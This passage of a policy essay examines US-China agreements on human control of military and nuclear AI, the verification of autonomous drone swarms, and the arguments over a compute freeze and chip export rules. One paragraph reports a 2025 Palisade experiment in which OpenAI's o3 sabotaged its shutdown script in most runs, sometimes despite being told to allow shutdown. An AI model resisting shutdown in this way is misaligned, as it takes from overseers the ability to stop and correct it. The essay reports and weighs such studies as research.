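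Each government also has reason to fear the other's mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If the Soviet Union had connected them to an automatic launch system, the error might have started a nuclear war. Americans would have died in that war, so the United States had as much interest as the Soviet Union in having a person check the warning.

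A country with missiles on submarines also loses little by keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons, because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack and its president can take ten minutes to decide. A government is more tempted to automate if it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that event, though accounts differ on how much it left to the officers on duty. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, and could lose the ship if a rule made them wait for a person to decide. The case for human control is therefore much stronger for nuclear launch than for fast conventional fighting.

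Finally, two leaders can agree on a rule of use in an afternoon, without inspectors, chip counts or new laws. But Biden and Xi could agree quickly because they were giving up something they did not want. *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports Sullivan saying that neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. The best defence of such a promise is that governments should make it before they are tempted to break it, while they lose nothing by making it. Sullivan himself called the agreement only "a good place to start".

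### From Lima to Shenzhen

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people must keep control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which rules out nothing in particular. Sullivan said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. The Chinese government's summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, so both sides had put the point in writing.

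The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that lead up to it. Either country could let AI interpret radar signals, estimate the size of an attack and draft the president's options. A president with three minutes to act on a false warning from such a system would still be in control under the Lima wording.

Trump and Xi reached their broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, described it on CNBC the next day. Mint calls him the lead American official on relations with China, which may explain why he announced a military understanding. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both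 sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Bessent gave three different rules. The first covers every military decision, the second covers only major actions, and one person could satisfy the third at the start of an operation. He was speaking off the cuff on television, so it would be unfair to read his words too strictly, but they are the most detailed account anyone has given, since neither government put the military rule in a written statement.

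In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also applies to civilian AI, though it doesn't mention military decisions. It is also Xi's own remark, not something the two leaders agreed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI.

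Trump's remarks don't settle the difference. Frudd reports that Trump told journalists the leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither phrase refers to military command. Most likely, the leaders did discuss human control, and Bessent described the conversation in more specific terms than Beijing wanted to publish. China may well accept his version in private, but it has not done so in public, so it could later deny having broken it.

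TechRadar points out that neither government has explained what counts as "major", how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. Launching a nuclear weapon is surely a major military action. Sinking a patrol boat or cutting off a city's electricity with a cyberattack that kills nobody might also be one. A thousand small drone strikes in a day would be a major attack even if no single strike was.

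### Wider agreements, and who stayed out

Governments have tried to spell out what the United States and China have left vague. The most detailed text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, test systems throughout their service life, train operators to understand the systems' limits, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text in November 2023.

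The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Both the United States and China endorsed that summit's own "call to action", which was general enough for almost every government to accept. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific "blueprint" that called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower version, without the word "informing". At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

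States have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

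About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. China is not among the opponents named there, but in 2022 it proposed a very narrow ban, whose targets included weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. A ban on such weapons would not cover a drone with a working off switch.

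The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for much more, urging governments in Geneva to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It also reminded them that, in a UN committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, still called the two-year process a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible.

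In the same week, the US government announced an understanding with China on human control and opposed binding negotiations on a closely related subject. One can defend both positions, since the Geneva proposals went further than Bessent's rule and would have covered weapons the Pentagon wants. But the episode weakens the idea that rules on use are easy to agree on. Two leaders have agreed easily in general terms, while the great powers have become less willing to sign as the texts have become more specific.

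### What the two militaries are building

On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States last created a military command in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth said war was changing faster than Pentagon procurement, and he wanted large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons alongside the expensive ones. The command should take about another year to set up, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Meanwhile, soldiers, engineers and private companies will work together to develop new systems quickly through a programme called Project Agincourt. They will test autonomous weapons in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth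 announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

China publishes less about its plans, but their direction is clear. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have since treated it as the next stage after computerised warfare. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. Governments choose what foreigners see at a parade, and this one gave very little evidence of which machines can attack without a person's approval.

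Neither programme has to conflict with the Shenzhen understanding. A government can buy 10,000 autonomous drones and still require an officer to approve each attack or each operation. It can also remove that requirement after buying them. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US military as it adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them.

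### One drone swarm and several readings of the rule

Suppose a colonel approves an attack by 200 drones on mobile air-defence vehicles. She specifies an area 20 kilometres square, a two-hour period and a list of vehicle types, then orders the launch. The drones search the area, compare their camera images with stored ones, divide the targets among themselves and attack. In the first ten minutes they choose 60 targets, and nobody looks at any of them before the drones strike.

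| Reading of the rule | Does the swarm comply? |
|---|---|
| A person must start the operation | Yes, the colonel approved it |
| A person must be able to call it off | Yes while the radio link works, but not if the enemy jams it |
| AI must not carry out a major action autonomously | No if the whole attack counts as one major action, but arguably yes if each strike counts separately |
| A person must take part in every military decision | No, if choosing a target is a decision |

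Bessent's last phrase, about launching an operation, supports the first reading, and his first phrase supports the fourth. The drones are autonomous weapons as defined in a 2023 Pentagon directive, because they select and attack targets without further intervention. The directive permits such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American lawyer could therefore say that the colonel exercised judgement when she fixed the area, the time and the target list. A Chinese lawyer could defend an identical Chinese attack in the same way, and each government could accuse the other of breaking the rule.

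Even the strictest reading might not achieve much. If an operator had to approve all 60 targets in those ten minutes, he would have ten seconds for each. Suppose the drones identify vehicles correctly 95% of the time. On average, three of the 60 targets would be something else, perhaps an ambulance or a farm truck, and the operator would have to find those three among 57 correct ones. People in that position tend to keep approving, so he might take part in every decision without changing any of them.

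### Why an outsider could not tell

An observer watching the attack by satellite would see drones fly into an area and hit vehicles. The drones would fly in much the same way whether or not an operator approved each target. The observer might intercept radio traffic between the drones and their base, but encrypted approvals look like any other encrypted data. If the traffic stopped, the drones could be choosing their own targets or attacking targets someone had approved before launch.

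Examining captured drones would not prove whether they had attacked without approval, because the same drone can often operate with or without it. An engineer may be able to add or remove the approval step with a software update, so a drone that passed inspection could attack without approval the next day. The commander's written orders and the drones' records would show what happened, but the government under suspicion holds both. Sharing them with a rival would also reveal how the drones recognise their targets, which would help the rival fool them.

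The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. For every attack, the weapon's owner would store the sensor images, the operator's identity and the command to fire. A computer would then calculate a short code from that record, and changing any detail of the record would produce a different code. The owner would deposit only the code with an international body, which could not work out the record from it. If somebody later alleged a violation, the owner would hand over the full record, and inspectors would recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the record.

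This would catch a government that rewrote its records after an accusation, but not one that had fabricated the approval from the start, for instance by having software enter an officer's name automatically. It also could not show whether the officer had looked at the picture. Human control depends partly on what the officer is thinking, which inspectors cannot observe.

The same difficulty applies to nuclear launch, since nobody outside a country can inspect how its leaders would receive and act on a warning. It does less harm there than with drone swarms, where the side that cheats may win the battle. A government that secretly automated its nuclear launch would gain little and risk destroying itself by accident.

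### Would the rules hold in a war?

Critics object that rules on use are least likely to be followed in war, when they matter most. A commander whose drones lose their radio links to jamming can bring them home or let them choose their own targets, and the second option will look better if the battle is going badly. Liao, who supports the understanding, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He expects fatal errors to happen "repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

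The history of submarine warfare supports the critics. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. Germany joined the agreement in 1936. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany, in September 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost surprise, its main advantage. Similarly, a drone that waits for permission loses speed, and permission may never arrive if the enemy is jamming the link.

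Poison gas is a more hopeful precedent. A 1925 protocol banned its use in war, but not its possession. The European powers kept stocks of it throughout the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, because they feared retaliation and because many officers disliked gas and had not planned to fight with it. But soldiers know when they have been gassed, whereas they might never learn that a drone had chosen its own target. Fear of retaliation would therefore do less to deter violations of a rule on autonomy.

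Defenders of the rules reply that an army fights largely as it has trained. If a navy designs its consoles so that an officer must confirm each attack, hires enough officers to do it and practises that way for years, it cannot easily do without those officers in the first week of a war. Its commanders will also have learned to distrust a system that attacks without confirmation. Promises between leaders can also become domestic rules that remain after those leaders have left office. In December 2024, a month after the Lima statement, Congress passed a defence act that made it US policy for AI not to compromise the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The statement may not have caused this, because the American military had followed the principle for years, but the law makes it harder for a future president to abandon the principle quietly.

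This reply is persuasive for nuclear weapons and large planned operations, where procedures change slowly and few people are involved. It is weaker for cheap drones. Project Agincourt is meant to let the US military change such weapons in rapid cycles, and a force that can adapt its software every few weeks can remove an approval step just as fast.

Rules may also help in a crisis that neither side wants. Suppose a Chinese drone boat fires on an American destroyer and Beijing blames a malfunction. If both countries have practised human control and said so publicly, the American president has some reason to believe that China did not mean to leave such a decision to a machine. But if the rule is that people must approve every attack, the president may instead conclude that a Chinese officer approved this one. Beijing would need to explain quickly what had gone wrong and who had the authority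 to order the boat to stop. It might be able to use the incident channel that CBS News reported in September, if the two governments agree that the channel covers military accidents. Liao wants them to work through such scenarios, because there are still few concrete accounts of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

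## The case against a freeze, from the leading state and from those behind

Rules on how AI is used don't change the American lead, which helps explain why Trump and Xi could agree on one so quickly. An agreement to freeze capability or compute would have to settle what happens to that lead. Opponents in Washington fear that a freeze would give up the lead, while opponents in Beijing fear it would make the lead permanent. Both fears can be reasonable because they concern different kinds of freeze.

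### What American officials say

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI developers to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, backed him. Trump refused, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks said the proposal looked like an attempt by established companies to preserve their advantage through rules that would hold back newer rivals.

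Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, above safety or job losses, and that Beijing was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in front, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). He had told CNBC much the same a month earlier, according to Avcioglu in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). If he is right that the talks depend on the American lead, a treaty that let China catch up would also remove China's reason to keep talking.

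Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, rejected a slowdown on 23 September as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. On the same day Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Stanley's phrase would describe that pause if Congress passed the bill and China did nothing. It would not describe a pause that both countries observed, and Sanders also wants Trump and Xi to negotiate one, along with a ban on superintelligence. Stanley added that up to two million people a week now use the Pentagon's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used any AI there before, but they would keep their current models under a freeze.

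Some American objections to a freeze would still apply if China kept its promises, so supporters of a halt have to answer them differently from the objections that depend on China breaking its promises.

### Objections that assume China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute long sceptical of arms control. They argue that a treaty would bind only one side, because American companies would largely obey it, knowing that American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They see the same pattern in China's trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They add that past treaties kept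 the United States from learning about the weapons they restricted, while a country that cheated kept learning.

McBride and Thierer (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They think governments cheat when their security is at stake, and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They cite China's refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, but if anything, that example counts against them. The blueprint was not binding, so a government that signs agreements and then ignores them had no reason to refuse.

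In December 2025 Bessent said that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*ABŞ maliyyə naziri*, 2025). But if China observed a freeze, its AI would not improve enough to get past the shield, so this argument justifies racing only if China would race in secret.

Supporters of a halt accept that Beijing might cheat, and they rely on inspection to stop it. The MIRI draft would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres, so compliance would not depend on a Chinese court. This answers the point about law well, but only if inspectors can find the clusters.

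China could raise the same objection about the United States. American courts can hold American companies to a treaty while it lasts, but a president can withdraw from it. Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the agreement's limits. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether his successor might withdraw from an AI treaty after taking office in 2029.

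Dodge and Hochberg also say that China strongly favors AI arms control because it plans to cheat and, being behind, gains when others slow down. They cite no Chinese document that states such a plan. If Beijing thought a freeze would hold back only the Americans, it would probably welcome calls for a slowdown, but in September it did the opposite.

### Objections that apply to an honest rival too

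Dodge and Hochberg's most important argument does not depend on Chinese motives. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number. AI, they argue, is a general-purpose capability. Within a single day the same model might do legal work, compose phishing emails and assist a protein designer. An inspector would see no change in the inventory. Two honest governments could therefore sign a limit on dangerous AI and still not know what to count. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.)

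Supporters of a halt answer that governments should count chips. Dodge and Hochberg anticipate this, arguing that computing time, models and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want Washington to control chips, chip-making tools and cloud access worldwide, which would require officials to count chips and check who uses them. They also show how badly the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. These leaks are as much evidence against the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer as against a treaty on compute.

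McBride and Thierer warn that monitoring could expose secrets. They expect it to require deep access to models, training data and code, and companies had refused even friendly AI safety institutes early access to their work. Even an honest Chinese inspector would learn more about how an American laboratory trains its models. The MIRI draft reduces this danger by regulating the size of training runs, but inspectors would still see the code and data for the larger ones.

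McBride and Thierer also object on free speech grounds. They ask who would decide what counts as a "safe" model, and warn that other governments could press the United States to give up First Amendment protections. A cap on training FLOP avoids most of this problem because it limits the amount of arithmetic regardless of what the model says, but a ban on publishing research, which the MIRI draft includes, does not avoid it at all.

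The United States also has to defend itself against attackers who would not sign any agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released, had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Five months earlier it had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and breached roughly four of them. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. Supporters of a halt can answer that under a worldwide freeze the attackers' models would stop improving too, while defenders could keep using existing models to fix old flaws.

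Dodge and Hochberg themselves provide some of the evidence for a halt. They describe a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade on whether AI models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg note that the tests were contrived, but they still say that AI weapons are developing "a mind of their own", and they recommend building them as fast as possible. A reader who takes that claim about the weapons seriously might well prefer the MIRI treaty.

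### Medicine, science and growth

A halt would also delay any benefits the next models would have brought, even if the rival kept to the agreement. McBride and Thierer list better health care, faster science, higher productivity, more effective government and stronger cyber defences. Their assurance in January 2025 that fears of AI-enabled attacks were overblown looks wrong now, but the potential benefits remain.

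Scher and colleagues reply that much of this work could continue. Their draft leaves medical diagnosis and drug discovery unrestricted and lets people keep using existing models. Specialised systems can also be small. By a common estimate, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so the draft would not have required its makers to report it. But the draft would forbid a more capable general-purpose model that could plan and run research across many fields. If most of the future benefit comes from models like that, exempting specialised ones would preserve rather little of it.

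The harm from a halt therefore depends on how much one expects from AI. If a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, it would lead to a million deaths, or about one in 8,000 of the people now alive. Counting only these people, the halt would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.0125 percentage points. If superintelligence would instead have prevented half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths, and the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by almost four percentage points.

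A halt that removed a 10% risk would pass both tests. One that only delayed the same risk by ten years might fail the second, so supporters of a halt also have to explain what people would do with the time. The optimist's case has a problem too, because a system powerful enough to prevent half of all deaths is the kind that Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could control.

### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

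Trump's objection applies even if China keeps to the agreement, because China could still catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes how much ground the United States would lose. Epoch, a research group, estimates from public releases that Chinese developers trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. They stay that close partly by training on the outputs of American models, buying datasets and training exercises that have become cheaper with age, and adopting efficiency improvements that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream.

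The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It calculated that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by copying from the outputs of American models. If American companies held new models for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute or on automated research would reduce the lead, though in ChinaTalk's judgement they probably would not eliminate it.

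These estimates rest on scarce evidence, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1, and others measure the gap differently. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at only two to three months, which would leave Washington little room to slow down alone. American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, Chinese developers will depend less on American releases, so slowing those releases will hold them back less.

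ChinaTalk's argument weakens Trump's claim that slowing down means losing, but it also weakens the case for a treaty, because a country that can safely slow down on its own doesn't need its rival to agree. The argument doesn't cover a complete American halt, because Chinese companies could then catch up with the last American model and continue by themselves, though more slowly.

### Why China's developers and scholars object

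Amodei's September essay linked the slowdown to stricter limits on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Chhabra (2025), also representing Anthropic, had already told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

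Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers reacted with disbelief. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that a pause is manageable for people who already have resources but not for those still building a career. He argued that a general pause threatens to shut rising companies out of the frontier before they can compete. An engineer at MiniMax asked why Americans always had the right to set the game and change its rules. Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing on behalf of smaller American companies.

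The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, shared the aim of containing China. That claim is unfair to Sanders, who wants both countries to pause, but it is fairly accurate about Amodei's plan, which he said should widen the American lead.

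The suspicion had grown in June, when the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, compared the demand to Cold War tactics. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that further pressure on Chinese models would backfire. In remarks published by her university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she predicts that China would stop chasing closed American models and compete through a worldwide ecosystem of open ones. Such an ecosystem would also make a freeze harder to enforce.

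### What Beijing has asked for

In its official texts, China asks for access to AI more than for limits on it. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about the shortage of chips. The plan covers infrastructure, open technology, help for developing countries, and the testing and management of risks, but sets no ceiling on capability or compute.

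Dodge and Hochberg read the proposed organisation as an attempt to rival the British and American AI safety institutes, spread technology to China and its allies, and slow the leader. Beijing would certainly gain influence from an organisation based in Shanghai. But if China wanted to trap the Americans in a freeze, it would presumably have proposed one, and the plan mostly encourages countries to build more AI. In May 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again put development first when he said, as Seth reports, that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance.

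Chinese officials and scholars acknowledge the dangers of AI. Since 2024, Chinese safety frameworks have considered AI systems that might independently expand their own resources and capabilities, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Experts cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks, and Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about a race to superintelligence. So Chinese objections to an American plan that would widen the gap do not show how Beijing would respond to equal terms, which nobody in Washington has offered.

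### The unequal-treaty objection

The best-known treaty with permanently unequal terms is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers commit to negotiating disarmament.

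India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the government adviser Jaswant Singh described the system as "nuclear apartheid". China also denounced the treaty for years and joined only in 1992, as one of the five members allowed to keep nuclear weapons. This history makes it hard to imagine Beijing accepting a lower status in a treaty on AI.

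The United States and China could also agree to keep the lead for themselves and hold the rest of the world behind them. Under the MIRI draft, they would be the only initial members of the council that sets the limits. A country like Brazil or India, which has yet to train a frontier model, could not build one later, and the parties could attack its data centres even if it had never signed. The nuclear treaty did not authorise such attacks. It also restricted a weapon, whereas an AI treaty would restrict a technology that a poor country might want for schools, hospitals and factories.

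Governments outside the two leading powers already worry about being left behind. McBride and Thierer describe European calls for "digital sovereignty" and quote Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, who predicts that AI will increase inequality between countries. In July 2024 more than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese UN resolution on helping developing countries develop AI. The United States also backed it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

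However, almost every state joined the nuclear treaty despite its unequal terms, many because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they resented the five powers. A country that feared another's superintelligence might make a similar choice. It would want more in return than the nuclear powers gave, since those powers still have their weapons more than half a century later.

### Where to set the ceiling

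Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 50. Without an agreement, each country would double the compute in its largest run every year.

| Terms of the freeze | United States | China | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays at its own level | Stays at 100 | Stays at 50 | Two to one permanently |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | Stays at 100 | Reaches 100 after one year | Gone after one year |
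| Equal ceiling of 50 | Drops to 50 | Stays at 50 | Gone at once for new models |
| Proportional ceilings, half as much again for each | Rises to 150 | Rises to 75 | Still two to one, but the gap grows from 50 units to 75 |
| Equal ceiling of 200, above both | Reaches 200 after one year | Reaches 200 after two years | Gone after two years |

The United States would choose the first or fourth row and China the second or third. Each could call its choice fair, because proportional ceilings allow both countries the same rate of growth and equal ceilings hold them to the same level. The high ceiling is the easiest to agree to, because the United States would keep its lead for two years, China would be sure of drawing level, and neither would have to stop anything immediately. Plan A sets such a ceiling at the level of top human experts. The high ceiling offers the least to people who think the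 dangerous level may lie between 100 and 200.

An equal limit on training would leave the United States ahead of China. The MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what both have already used, so it would constrain new models in both countries. But the United States would still have stronger existing models and more chips to run them on, so a Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask for more than an equal ceiling.

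What each side will accept also depends on what it expects without a deal. Suppose Washington expects to be 12 months ahead in five years, while Beijing expects the lead to have shrunk to two months by then, and each would give up three months of its relative position to escape the dangers of a race. Washington would then accept only a freeze that left it at least nine months ahead, and Beijing only one that left it at most five months behind, so no freeze would satisfy both.

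If each feared the race enough to give up six months, Washington would accept an American lead of six months or more and Beijing one of eight months or less, so they could settle on seven. They could also settle if both expected a seven-month lead and feared the race even slightly. Much of the problem is that each government is confident about its own prospects. If McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, that belief makes a freeze harder to agree, whether or not it is correct.

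### The chip rule of 16 November

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) accept that China will not agree to permanent second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade limits that would severely restrict Chinese AI, to encourage a mutual deal. In the example above, if a threat raised Beijing's forecast of the American lead from two months to six, Beijing would be willing to accept a nine-month lead, which is exactly Washington's minimum. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department went beyond threats.

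A new US rule covers chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power that they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about five and a half weeks to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and almost 13 years to finish the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to do research, but not enough to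 train a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates and, with an exception for some American companies, for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These countries have no say in the rivalry and already need American permission to build large data centres. They would have good reason to expect similar treatment under a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

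*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule as Trump was leaving to meet Xi, and that it took effect on 19 November, the day the two met. The article also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Chinese officials thus heard offers of cooperation on AI from Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department had just helped cut their companies off from foreign computing power. Beijing condemned the rule as coercion and interference, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Skandal um Nvidia* (2026), and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

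China has the means to retaliate. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's hold over critical raw materials as a way to cut short the AI ambitions of the United States and its partners. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in November, according to The Straits Times. The wider trade truce has a deadline of 10 January 2027. If Beijing retaliates against pressure, both countries will face worse prospects without a deal. That might push them towards an agreement on AI, or it might use up the goodwill they need to negotiate one.

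Pressure also works only if the other side expects relief in return. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the American administration. If so, they may doubt that Trump could lift the curbs even if he promised to. Congress may be stricter still after January, since Democrats have signalled they will push for tougher chip controls. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it signs, they give it a reason to build its own chips faster instead of an incentive to agree.

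The rule may incidentally make a compute freeze easier to inspect. Data centres must now find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each receives, and inspectors would need much the same records. But Washington built this register to shut Chinese companies out, so it is a poor starting point for a joint one.

### What each side could offer

Side payments could make an unequal freeze acceptable. In the first version of the example, Washington wanted a lead of at least nine months and Beijing would accept no more than five, so a payment worth four months to Beijing would make a deal possible, provided that Washington lost nothing by making it. That rules out chips, the most obvious offer, because if China could train models on them, Washington would lose whatever ground Beijing gained.

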